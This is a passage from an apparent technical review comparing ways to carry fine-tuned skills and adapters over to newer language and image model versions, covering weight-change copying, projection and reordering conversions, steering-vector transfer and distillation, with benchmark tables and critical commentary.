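Lin and colleagues tested larger gaps between versions using OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate checkpoints from pretraining. They treated five checkpoints as successive versions. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from the main stage of pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second stage, which used better web data and specialised scientific and mathematical text. The researchers fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples and copied each weight change to the other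 four checkpoints. The table gives the scores on GSM8K.

| Added to the checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Change from checkpoint 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Change from checkpoint 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Change from checkpoint 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Change from checkpoint 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
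| Change from checkpoint 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Direct fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The change from checkpoint 4 raised checkpoint 5's score from 65.5 to 77.1, slightly above the result of direct fine-tuning. The change from checkpoint 1 lowered the score to 19.6, so copying the older maths skill removed most of the new model's existing ability on this test. On MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, checkpoint 5 scored 16.6 alone, 34.2 with the change from checkpoint 4, 15.6 with the change from checkpoint 1, and 33.0 after direct fine-tuning.

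Lin and colleagues conclude that copying works best between models that are close together, probably because they have linear mode connectivity. They infer this from the scores and do not report loss barriers between the checkpoints. They also conclude that a base model needs a certain level of ability to make good use of a copied change. The table can't separate these two explanations, because checkpoints 4 and 5 are the most capable and also only 6,000 steps apart, while neighbouring checkpoints in the first stage are at least 300,000 steps apart. Among the first-stage checkpoints, copying from a neighbour always helped but never came near direct fine-tuning. The best case was checkpoint 3, which rose from 24.4 to 39.8, compared with 60.4 after its own fine-tuning.

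Some skills transfer between distant checkpoints better than others. In another test, the researchers took the complete weight change of OLMo 2 Instruct, the developers' own fine-tune of the finished model, and added it to checkpoint 3. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 15.7 to 68.3, close to OLMo 2 Instruct's 75.6. The score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose only from 24.4 to 40.2, far below OLMo 2 Instruct's 85.3. Instruction following apparently depends less than math does on what the second stage of pretraining added.

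How well an old adapter works on a newer version depends on more than the amount of training between the two versions. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, computer science papers and finally news articles, for 6,000 steps each. After each stage, they attached the same old adapter and tested the model on MMLU. It always scored lower than the original base model with the adapter, but higher than the updated model without it. The highest of the four scores came after the news articles, when the base model had received the most extra training. Xu and colleagues suggest that news is closer to the text Llama was first trained on, so the last stage may have undone some of the earlier drift.

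### Skills from reinforcement learning

Many of the newest fine-tunes use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The resulting weight changes can also be copied to a newer version, although the gains vary.

Lin and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an openly documented fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lin and colleagues measured the total weight change after each stage and added it to the Llama 3.0 base. The reinforcement learning stage raised Tülu's GSM8K score from 84.1 to 87.9. Between the copies made from the same two stages, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.1, so the whole gain carried over. On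 MATH, the last stage raised Tülu's score by one point but lowered the copy's by half a point.

Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, trained a language model on maths problems with reinforcement learning and copied the weight change to a more distantly related model. That model, Qwen3-VL-8B, combines a Qwen3 language model with a part that reads images. Adding the full change raised its score on MathVista, a test of maths problems with pictures, from 75.0 to only 76.1.

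The researchers then used singular value decomposition to split the change to each matrix into separate directions, ordered by size. They kept only the largest direction and scaled it up to the size of the original change. For their main comparison, they moved Qwen3-VL-8B 5 per cent of the way towards the trained language model. It scored 76.7 with the full change and 81.0 with only the largest direction. Keeping sixteen directions gave 78.3, and random directions of the same size gave about 74. The single direction beat the full change in 12 of 15 comparisons across three models and five tests, so much of a weight change may be specific to the model it came from.

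In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026), the two models even generate text in different ways. An ordinary language model writes one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, in a flexible order. Developers often make a diffusion model by training an ordinary one further, sometimes on hundreds of billions of tokens. Dream-7B was made this way from Qwen2.5-7B. Qin and colleagues took the weight change of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scaled it by a factor chosen using one of the tests, and added it to Dream-7B's base version, whose score on MATH-500 rose by 19.4 points. They also report gains from adding weight changes produced by reinforcement learning.

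They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B on the same 100,000 maths problems, and did the same for a pair of programming models. Copying the weight change produced much of the improvement that direct fine-tuning did, and in some cases more. Yet the two weight changes were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.009 for maths and 0.016 for programming. The two changes had much more similar effects on Dream-7B's internal representations.

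Qin and colleagues' results show that a copied change can work well without resembling the one that retraining would have produced. This is a problem for Lin and colleagues' starting hypothesis, which explains why copying works by assuming that the same fine-tuning produces nearly the same weight change on both versions. Cao and colleagues did find a clear similarity between the changes in the two Llama Instruct models, which they attribute to shared training data. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the changes from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are also nearly perpendicular, and treats the reinforcement learning change as a separate skill that can be moved between models.

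### Copying as a head start for retraining

An operator who can do some training may still save time by copying the old change first. Lin and colleagues tested this on the five OLMo 2 checkpoints by copying the change between them, then fine-tuning each resulting model on the same maths examples as before. All 20 combinations beat direct fine-tuning on GSM8K, by 0.5 to 6.9 points, and 17 of the 20 beat it on MATH500. Even models that scored badly right after the copy recovered, such as checkpoint 5 with the change from checkpoint 1, which started at 19.6 and finished at 78.6, above the 75.5 from direct fine-tuning. The models with a copied change also reached high scores in fewer steps.

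The comparison is not quite even, because each copied model had two fine-tuning runs on the same examples, one on the old checkpoint and one on the new. Some of its lead may therefore come from more training in total. An operator who already has the old fine-tune, though, would only need to do the second run. On three further tests, two of them also maths word problems, checkpoint 5 did about as well whether or not it started from the copied weight change.

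Lin and colleagues extend this into a procedure for base models that change regularly, which they call recycling-then-finetuning:

1. Fine-tune the first base model.
2. When a new base model arrives, subtract the old base model from its fine-tune and add the difference to the new one.
3. Fine-tune the result, and repeat from step 2 at the next update.

Each version then inherits the accumulated training of all the earlier ones. At checkpoint 3, the GSM8K score was 67.0 with this method, compared with 62.7 from copying only the change from a single fine-tuning of checkpoint 2 and 60.4 with no copying. By checkpoint 5, the advantage of accumulation had almost disappeared, at 77.5 against 77.2.

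Xu and colleagues' method, ReLoRA, adjusts the starting point before the training begins. It combines the old adapter's change, ΔΘᵢ, with a compressed version of the developer's own change to the base model, ΔΘ:

starting adapter = α × compressed ΔΘ + β × ΔΘᵢ

A search tries 20 pairs of values for α and β on 512 examples and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. In a preliminary test on 20News, in which a model sorts documents into 20 topics, accuracy was 35.6 per cent with both values set to 1 and 77.2 per cent with α set to 0.6 and β to 1.9. The corresponding scores on MMLU were 52.4 and 73.4.

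In Xu and colleagues' equations, plain copying corresponds to an α of 0 and a β of 1. The 35.6 per cent result instead set α to 1, which adds most of the developer's change a second time because the updated base model already contains ΔΘ. In the main experiments, the search chose α between 0.1 and 0.7 and β between 1.4 and 1.9, so the old adapter worked best when amplified. Cao and colleagues varied the size of the Llama change from half to one and a half times the original and mostly found the best scores near the original size. The right strength evidently depends on the models and the task.

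ReLoRA then trains the adapter in two stages. The first stage applies a penalty that grows with the square of the adapter's distance from its starting point, which keeps the adapter in a region that already works. The second stage makes the penalty ten times weaker so that the adapter can adjust more freely to the task. On Llama 3.1 8B after an update with OpenOrca, ReLoRA averaged 89.9 per cent accuracy over six tasks, compared with 88.8 for retraining from scratch and 89.2 for plain copying followed by ordinary fine-tuning.

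The larger benefit is speed. Xu and colleagues report that on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ReLoRA reached 91 per cent accuracy 8.9 times sooner than retraining from scratch, in 28,802 seconds instead of 255,328. The second figure, about 4,255 minutes, is hard to reconcile with the 2,791 minutes the paper gives for the entire process of retraining on MNLI. Over all six tasks, ReLoRA was 2.3 times faster, taking 5,437 minutes, including the search for α and β, compared with 12,628 from scratch. Plain copying followed by fine-tuning was already 1.9 times faster than retraining from scratch, so most of the saving comes from simply reusing the old adapter.

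Xu and colleagues estimated that a provider with 2,000 adapters would need 8,000 GPU-hours to retrain them for each update. If the overall speed-up held at that scale, ReLoRA would reduce this to about 3,450 GPU-hours. The provider would still have to run a training job for every adapter and keep the training data for each one.

### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all these experiments use open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the largest has 70 billion. Some of the new versions are also artificial. Khan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues made theirs by training on small public datasets, mostly through adapters, whereas a developer's update may involve far more data and several kinds of training. The update that Chen and colleagues studied, for example, changed the position encoding as well as the weights, so the old adapter received different activations from those it was trained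 on.

The choice of baseline can make copying look better than it is. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning scores 26.2 on MMLU, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Lin and colleagues measured 66.8 for the same model with a different test procedure. Much of an adapter's apparent gain can therefore come from teaching the model how to answer the test. The Llama and medical experiments also don't compare copying with repeating the same fine-tuning on the new base model. Meta's newer Instruct model is not a substitute for that comparison, because Meta changed the fine-tuning as well as the base.

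Most of the tests have short answers that a program can mark. The old Turkish fine-tune and its copy both scored 43.2, but Lin and colleagues report only total scores, so the number of negative flips is unclear.

The successful cases involve models with shared ancestry or from the same family. Rinaldi and colleagues report that copied changes often fail between models that developers pretrained separately, because the two sets of weights are misaligned. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) states that fine-tuned expertise cannot be directly reused on a new version. That is closer to the truth for separately pretrained models, but the Llama results show that it is too strong for closely related ones.

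## Experiments that convert adapters between architectures

Researchers try to convert an adapter when copying it to another model fails, either because the two models' matrices differ in shape or because the models were pretrained separately. Some methods need only the two base models' weights, while others run both models on the same inputs and compare their activations.

Adapter conversion has so far worked best between image generators, where the new model was a smaller or slightly altered version of the old one. Conversion between unrelated language models has added little to what the new base model could already do.

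### Projecting the old change onto the new weights

Two methods from the chip maker Qualcomm, LoRA-X and ProLoRA, use only the weights. Both begin with the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the corresponding output directions, and Σ gives the strength of each pair. The directions with a strength above zero make up the matrix's subspace. The remaining directions, which are inputs that the matrix maps to zero and outputs that it never produces, make up its null space.

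Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, propose an adapter designed for conversion from the start. Training keeps the old matrix's U and V fixed and learns only changes to its 320 largest singular values. The adapter can therefore strengthen or weaken features that the base model already has, but it can't add new ones. It takes up 0.16 MB, compared with 34 MB for an ordinary adapter of rank 32. To convert it, the method projects the weight change onto the subspace of the new matrix:

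ΔW′ = U′U′ᵀ ΔW V′V′ᵀ

where U′ and V′ hold the directions that the new matrix uses.

Most existing adapters can also change the matrix outside its subspace. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* by Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) describes ProLoRA, a method that splits such an adapter's change into a part inside the old matrix's subspace and a part in its null space. ProLoRA projects the first part onto the new matrix's subspace and the second onto the new matrix's null space, then adds the results.

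A small example shows what these projections keep. Suppose the old weight change is the matrix (1, 4; 3, 5), where the semicolon separates the rows.

| Old base matrix | New base matrix | Subspace part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0; 0, 0) | (3, 0; 0, 0) | (1, 0; 0, 0) | (1, 0; 0, 5) |
| (2, 0; 0, 1) | (3, 0; 0, 2) | (1, 4; 3, 5) | (1, 4; 3, 5) |
| (2, 0; 0, 0) | (0, 0; 0, 3) | (0, 0; 0, 0) | (0, 0; 0, 0) |

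In the top row, both base matrices use only the first coordinate. The subspace projection keeps the 1, and the null-space projection keeps the 5. The 4 and the 3 connect the subspace with the null space, so both projections remove them.

The base matrices in the middle row use both coordinates and have no null space, so projection leaves the change unaltered. The same holds for every square matrix of full rank, where conversion just copies the change.

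In the bottom row, the new matrix has the same function as the old one, but in the other coordinate. Swapping the coordinates of the change would give the right answer, (5, 3; 4, 1), but projection removes the entire change. These methods select parts of a change without reordering or rotating it, so they suit new models that keep the old model's coordinates.

### Image generators and their smaller relatives

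Farhadzadeh and colleagues tested both methods on that kind of model. Their old models were Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the larger SDXL, which generate images from text. The new ones included SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from SDXL, and a version of v1.5 that Qualcomm had pruned and distilled. The researchers also used two Realistic Vision models, which share the architectures of v1.5 and SDXL.

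Before converting an adapter, the methods match blocks by comparing the singular directions of the old and new matrices. One block in SSD-1B had a similarity below 0.4 with the SDXL block in the same position, so the researchers gave it the adapter from a block three places later. A few blocks had no good match and received no adapter.

The adapters taught the models visual styles, such as origami, from sets of 52 to 90 images. With LoRA-X, converted adapters scored about the same as retrained ones on HPSv2, a measure of image quality and fit to the prompt. In the "BlueFire" style, for example, the pruned model scored 0.307 with a converted adapter and 0.296 with a retrained one, while SSD-1B scored 0.300 with the converted adapter and 0.316 with the retrained one.

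This score is a weak test of whether the style carried over. In the ProLoRA paper, Realistic Vision scores 0.311 on the painting style with no adapter, 0.303 with a retrained adapter and 0.298 with a converted one, so a model that does not reproduce the style can score higher than one that does. For ProLoRA, Farhadzadeh and colleagues added a measure of the distance in style between the images and those from a retrained adapter. The table gives this distance for the origami style on SSD-1B, where lower is better.

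| Adapter on SSD-1B | Distance in style |
|---|---|
| None | 0.239 |
| Copied from SDXL, blocks in matching positions | 0.197 |
| Copied from SDXL, blocks matched by similarity | 0.166 |
| ProLoRA, null-space part only | 0.212 |
| ProLoRA, subspace part only | 0.134 |
| ProLoRA, both parts | 0.025 |

ProLoRA removed about nine tenths of the distance, far more than copying did. It is not entirely clear why the null-space part helps so much. A full-rank matrix has a null space on at most one side, so the null-space term in the published formula is zero. The benefit presumably comes from matrices below full rank, or from code that projects the adapter's B and A separately.

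The improvement was smaller for some other pairs. For the BlueFire style on Realistic Vision v3.0, conversion reduced the distance only from 0.0084 to 0.0061.

Farhadzadeh and colleagues also converted adapters that teach a model to draw one particular object, such as someone's dog or backpack. They measured how closely the generated images resembled the object. SSD-1B scored 0.352 with no adapter, 0.475 with a copied one, 0.501 with one converted by ProLoRA and 0.539 with a retrained one. Conversion kept about 80 per cent of the gain from retraining, and copying kept about two thirds.

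Converting an adapter took 271 seconds on one data-centre GPU. At the speed the paper reports, 2,000 steps of ordinary training would take about 70 minutes. Retraining was also faster when it started from a converted adapter. An adapter that started from ProLoRA scored 0.524 after 250 steps, while one that started from random numbers needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.539.

Errors may build up over repeated upgrades. When the researchers converted the origami adapter to Realistic Vision and then to the pruned model, the distance was 0.0045, compared with 0.0025 for a direct conversion. The distance hardly changed for the other two styles.

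In each of these pairs, both models belong to the same family, either v1.5 or SDXL. Farhadzadeh and colleagues estimated from the models' weights that moving adapters between the two families would be harder than moving them within either one, and they leave such transfers to future research.

### Image classifiers with separate pretraining

Separately pretrained models may have the same units in a different order. TransFusion, the method that Rinaldi and colleagues propose in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, tries to recover that order from the weights before adding the old change. It has four steps:

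1. Pair each attention head in the old model with one in the new model. The method compares the singular values of the heads' query, key and value matrices, which stay the same when rows or columns change places.
2. Reorder the units inside each pair of heads so that the old weights resemble the new ones as closely as possible.
3. Reorder the feed-forward units in the same way, and adjust the connections that bypass each layer so that the old network still computes the same function.
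4. Apply the whole reordering to the old weight change and add it to the new base model.

Earlier methods treated all the heads of a layer as one large matrix, so they could mix units from different heads. When they did, the reordered model no longer matched the original.

Rinaldi and colleagues tested TransFusion on two image models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The table shows accuracy in per cent on satellite images (EuroSAT), traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) and textures (DTD).

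| New model | EuroSAT | GTSRB | SVHN | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight change | 49.0 | 43.4 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Old change copied | 41.4 | 38.0 | 24.0 | 47.4 |
| Old change reordered | 54.0 | 44.5 | 49.6 | 47.7 |

Reordering prevented the damage that copying caused, but it transferred little of the skill. The old fine-tunes scored well above 95 per cent on the first three tasks and 75 per cent on textures. The paper does not give results for retraining the new model, and this omission makes gains of one to five points look better than they are.

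The researchers also used ten labelled examples per class to tune how strongly to apply the change in each layer. This raised the gain from 5 to 10 points on EuroSAT and from 3.6 to 10.5 points on house numbers, a bigger improvement than the reordering had produced.

A reordering can't connect models of different widths. For that case, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, put the rotation argument into practice. Their method, Theseus, runs both base models on the same inputs and records the vectors that enter and leave each layer. It then finds the rotation-like matrices Q that best turn the old vectors into the new ones, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. The converted change is

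ΔW′ = Q_out ΔW Q_inᵀ

The inputs need no labels. When the new model is wider, this conversion also keeps the overall size of the change the same.

The researchers moved fine-tunes for eight image tasks to a wider model with different pretraining data. The new model averaged 58.8 per cent without the fine-tunes and 58.5 per cent when they padded the old weight changes with zeros to fit. Theseus raised the average to 66.6 per cent, using two batches of inputs. Fine-tuning the new model directly gave 90.4 per cent, so conversion recovered about a quarter of the possible gain. The gains varied a lot by task. The score rose from 39.2 to 59.3 per cent on house numbers, but only from 84.5 to 84.9 per cent on car models.

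The restriction to rotations was important. When the researchers allowed any matrix that fitted the activations, the average fell to 42.4 per cent with one batch of inputs and 52.3 per cent with two. A small sample leaves many directions undetermined, and an unrestricted fit can greatly amplify the change in those directions.

### Language models

The Qualcomm researchers tested text only between two checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open language model. In the conversation summary test, which measured word overlap with a reference summary, a converted adapter scored 0.343, a retrained one 0.346 and a copied one 0.321. The two checkpoints have the same architecture, so this is a refresh and not a generation upgrade. The researchers also give no score for the checkpoint without an adapter.

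In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) attempted a harder conversion, moving adapters between models from different developers (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). Their method takes the 320 strongest singular directions of each weight matrix in the old model and of its counterpart in the new one. It computes a matrix that maps the old directions onto the new ones, then projects the adapter's weight change onto the mapped directions. It needs no data, and a conversion took about six minutes on one GPU.

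A perfect fit in the alignment step is no evidence that the paired directions have the same meaning in both models, because some matrix can always turn one set of 320 perpendicular directions into any other such set. The published formula works only if the old and new matrices have the same size. The four models all have different widths, so the code must contain something the formula leaves out.

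Xia and colleagues do compare their converted adapters with both the new model without an adapter and retraining. The table gives percentage accuracy on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text).

| New model | Test | No adapter | Converted | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Challenge | 68.4 | 70.7 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ARC-Challenge | 71.4 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
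| Qwen2.5 3B | ARC-Challenge | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ARC-Challenge | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HellaSwag | 56.6 | 56.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HellaSwag | 52.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HellaSwag | 60.4 | 60.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | HellaSwag | 49.8 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

They conclude that conversion comes close to retraining, with an average relative gain over the bare model of 0.85 per cent, against 0.98 per cent for retraining. Across all 16 cases in their results, including two further tests, the average gain is 0.67 per cent for conversion and 1.32 per cent for retraining. Two ARC-Challenge results account for about four fifths of the total gain from conversion. In 13 of the 16 cases, the converted adapter changed the bare model's score by less than half a per cent.

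Retraining did little to improve scores on most of these tests, so an adapter that does almost nothing will score nearly as well. HellaSwag on Llama is the most useful comparison because retraining added more than four points there, while conversion added only 0.1.

Xia and colleagues suggest that conversion works better between models with similar architectures, but their averages for individual pairs give this only mixed support. Adapters from Gemma, which they class as less similar to Llama, improved Llama's score by 2.6 per cent. Those from Qwen2.5 1.5B improved it by 1.7 per cent, and those from Qwen2.5 3B lowered it slightly.

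LoRASuite (2025) converts an adapter for use with an upgraded language model, then fine-tunes it briefly on the new model. For the conversion, it pairs old and new layers by centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure described earlier, and pairs attention heads by cosine similarity. It then multiplies the adapter's change to each head by weights from both base models. In its developers' tests on maths tasks, LoRASuite beat full retraining by an average of 1.4 points with MiniCPM models and 6.6 points with Qwen models, while reducing computing time by 78 per cent.

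Those results include the fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the skill the conversion carried over. A lead of 6.6 points over full retraining may also mean the retraining was poorly tuned. Chen and colleagues implemented the conversion from its published equations and tested it on an upgrade to Phi-4-mini. It enlarged the query, key and value changes by a factor of 5 to 61, and the model performed worse than it did with no adapter. Their test covered one implementation on one pair of models, so it doesn't refute the original results. But it is a rare independent check, since the developers of the other conversion methods tested their own work.

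None of these language models has linear-attention layers like those in Qwen3.5, so the tests don't cover that kind of upgrade.

### Old adapters as a starting point for new tasks

An old adapter may be useful on a new base model even if its original skill doesn't carry over. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 28 text-task adapters for Qwen2.5-7B as starting points for training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also reads images. For each new task, the system picks the adapter whose description is most similar to the task's.

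The researchers ran the same 461 text sequences through both models and used regression to find matrices that turn the new model's activations into approximations of the old model's. During training on the new task, each matrix sits in front of the old adapter's A and stays fixed while A and B change. Afterwards, the researchers multiply the matrix into A, which leaves an ordinary adapter for the new model. They need to fit the matrices only once for each pair of base models and can reuse them for every adapter.

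On ten text tasks with up to about 3,000 training examples each, this gave an average accuracy of 83.3 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent for a new adapter trained from random starting values. Much of the gain came from one task, deciding whether a story contains the answer to a "why" question, where accuracy rose by 4.6 points. Without that task, the average gain is 0.8 points.

The differences between repeated runs are large by comparison. Dinh and colleagues ran the ten tasks in four different orders, because adapters trained on earlier tasks could serve as starting points for later ones. The system never selected any of those adapters, so the order should not have affected the starting adapters. Yet the effect on rating Amazon products ranged from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 3.

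The cause of the average gain is also unclear. The old adapters had ranks from 8 to 128, while the new ones always had rank 16, so some of the gain may come from size. Dinh and colleagues did not run the old adapters without the fitted matrices, a test that would have shown whether the conversion helped at all. Because GRAFT needs labelled examples of each new task, it can make retraining easier but cannot replace it.

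### Moving a direction instead of an adapter

Several research groups have moved steering vectors, which are much simpler than adapters, from one language model to another. A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from a model's activations while the model runs. It can, for example, make the output less toxic without changing the weights.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights could steer the version with 8 billion. Vectors meant to reduce toxic text also transferred between GPT-2 models. In most cases, the transferred vectors had much the same effect as the new model's own. The method depends on the two models arranging their output tokens in similar ways, which is more likely within a model family.

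Other methods learn the map from activations. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fits a matrix and a constant vector that turn a small model's activations into a larger one's, and uses them to steer Gemma 9B. For models that call software tools, *PRISM* (2026) reduces each model's activations to their main directions, then uses regression to predict the larger model's reduced activations from the smaller model's.

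The choice of layers matters here too. The simplest method matches layers by relative depth, so a layer halfway through one model is paired with a layer halfway through the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) instead lets each layer correspond to several layers in the other model, which transferred steering vectors better than matching by depth on all three of its datasets.

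These results support the idea that related models represent some concepts in ways that a matrix can translate. Moving a skill is harder because an adapter's contribution, BAx, depends on the input x, while a steering vector usually adds the same numbers whatever the input. The adapter described earlier also has 17.4 million numbers, while a steering vector for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048. A converter has to translate both the inputs that each pair of B and A matrices responds to and the outputs it produces, and a mistake in an early layer alters the inputs to all the later ones.

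Steering also mostly strengthens or weakens behaviour the new model is already capable of. A direction for politeness may work well in a new model, but it contains no information about how a particular company's database is organised.

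## Experiments that teach the new model from the old one's outputs

Distillation passes on the old fine-tune's behaviour instead of its weights, so the old model (the "teacher") and the new one (the "student") can have different layers, sizes and vocabularies. In a study of three real generation upgrades, distillation kept nearly all of the old fine-tunes' accuracy, while copying and conversion failed. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and sometimes picks up traits that appear nowhere in the training text.

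### Matching the old model's outputs

Distillation has three steps:

1. Choose prompts that resemble the inputs of the task.
2. Run the old fine-tune on them and record its answers, or the probabilities it gives to the possible answers.
3. Train the new model, or an adapter on it, to reproduce the records.

If the task is to choose from a fixed list of labels, the developer can record a probability for every label. Let T be the teacher's probabilities and S the student's. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

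KL(T‖S) = sum over the labels of T × ln(T/S)

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose a teacher gives a film a probability of 0.7 for the tag "dark comedy" and 0.3 for "violence". The table shows the KL divergence for three possible students. It also shows the loss, −ln S, when the training target is only the teacher's top label.

| Student's probabilities | KL divergence | Loss with only the top label |
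|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.154 | 0.105 |

When the top label is the only target, the loss keeps falling as the student's probability for that label rises. The KL divergence is instead lowest when the student matches the teacher's probability of 0.7, so the student also learns that the film's label was uncertain.

This is harder when the two models have different vocabularies, because their lists of output probabilities do not match. Heirloom, Chen and colleagues' system for phones, compares labels instead. Each model processes the prompt in its own vocabulary. The system takes the model's score for the first token of each label and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives both models one probability for each of the 15 film tags. If two labels begin with the same token, the system uses the first position where they differ.

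Free text has no such list of labels, so the teacher writes an answer, which the student splits into tokens from its own vocabulary and trains on. This discards the probabilities of the words the teacher did not choose. Some of that information can be kept by sorting both models' probabilities by size and comparing largest with largest, whichever tokens they belong to. Chen and colleagues tried this for writing headlines and found no clear improvement.

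### Film tags across three upgrades

Chen and colleagues tested Heirloom on film tags from 19 people in LaMP, a public collection of personal histories. Each person had tagged between 92 and 251 films. For each base model, they trained a general tagging adapter on other people's films, as a phone vendor might. They then trained it further on three quarters of a person's films to make the old personal model, and tested it on the remaining quarter. They did this four times, with a different quarter as the test set each time.

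When the base model was upgraded, the simulated phone still had up to 128 of the film descriptions but none of the tags. Distillation started from the vendor's adapter for the new base model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal model | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model with the vendor's adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
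| Distilled on stored films | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Distilled on other people's films | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Distilled on invented films | 53.1 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
| Distilled from a non-personal teacher | 43.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Retrained with the tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

The vendor's adapter alone lost 12 to 15 points. Distillation on the stored films scored 1.9 and 0.6 points above the old personal model on the two Qwen upgrades and 0.3 points below it on the Phi upgrade. Retraining with the tags gained 0.1 to 2.4 points. With 19 people, the differences between distillation and retraining are within the margin of error on all three upgrades.

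As a control, the researchers used the same training procedure and stored films with a non-personal teacher, the old base model with the vendor's adapter. The resulting models were 10.6 to 15.0 points worse than the old personal model. Distillation therefore succeeded because of what the personal model had learned about its owner, not because of extra practice at tagging films.

The teacher trained on the stored films with their tags, so when it sees them again, it mostly reproduces the tags the person chose. This helps accuracy, but it also means that deleting the tags protects the owner's privacy less than it seems to, because the adapter can still reproduce many of them.

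Other people's films are a better test of whether the skill itself transfers, because the old personal adapter had not learned its owner's tags for them. Distillation on 512 of these films lost 0.5 to 1.9 points, and distillation on film descriptions invented by the new base model lost 1.3 to 2.2 points. Both methods did far better than starting again from the vendor's adapter.

Training on only the teacher's top label lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points compared with matching all 15 probabilities. Reducing the stored films to 32 did not change the old accuracy on the smallest upgrade but lowered it by 3.5 and 2.5 points on the other two.

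Overall, distillation preserved more of the old personal model's correct answers than retraining did. On the three upgrades, the distilled models got 14, 15 and 13 per cent of those answers wrong, compared with 21, 15 and 17 per cent for the retrained models. Distillation trains the new model to reproduce the old model's answers, including the wrong ones, while retraining uses the owner's tags and so corrects more of the old mistakes but also loses more of the old correct answers.

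### Copying and conversion on the same task

Chen and colleagues also tested the refresh from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where the old adapter fits without changes.

| Model after the refresh | Accuracy | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Old personal model, before the refresh | 58.9 | – |
| Old adapter copied | 51.6 | 23% |
| Distilled on stored films | 58.1 | 13% |
| Retrained with the tags | 58.3 | 17% |
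| Vendor's adapter | 44.5 | 37% |

The copied adapter kept about half of the personal model's lead over the vendor's adapter. Copying did worse here than in most of the tests with Llama 3.0 and 3.1, which shows that a shared architecture and vocabulary do not make copying safe.

The copied adapter was not a useful starting point for further training either. Starting from it instead of the vendor's new adapter lowered final accuracy by 1.0 point for retraining and 5.1 points for distillation. Lin and colleagues had found that a copied change improved later fine-tuning, but they compared it with starting from a base model that had no task training. The vendor's adapter could already tag films on the new model, so it was a much better starting point than a base model.

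On the Phi upgrade, copying only the old matrices that fit the new model raised accuracy by 0.3 points over using no adapter. Chen and colleagues' implementation of the LoRASuite conversion reduced accuracy from 26.3 to 8.9 per cent. Fine-tuning the converted adapter on up to 100 tagged films brought accuracy back to 26.2 per cent, while the same fine-tuning starting from the vendor's adapter reached 57.7 per cent.

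To find the cause, they converted one person's adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to the same model. A correct conversion would have changed nothing, but accuracy fell by 25.8 points. The published formula multiplies by transposed weight matrices, whereas an exact conversion would need inverses. When they used approximate inverses instead, the adapter barely changed.

### Ratings and headlines

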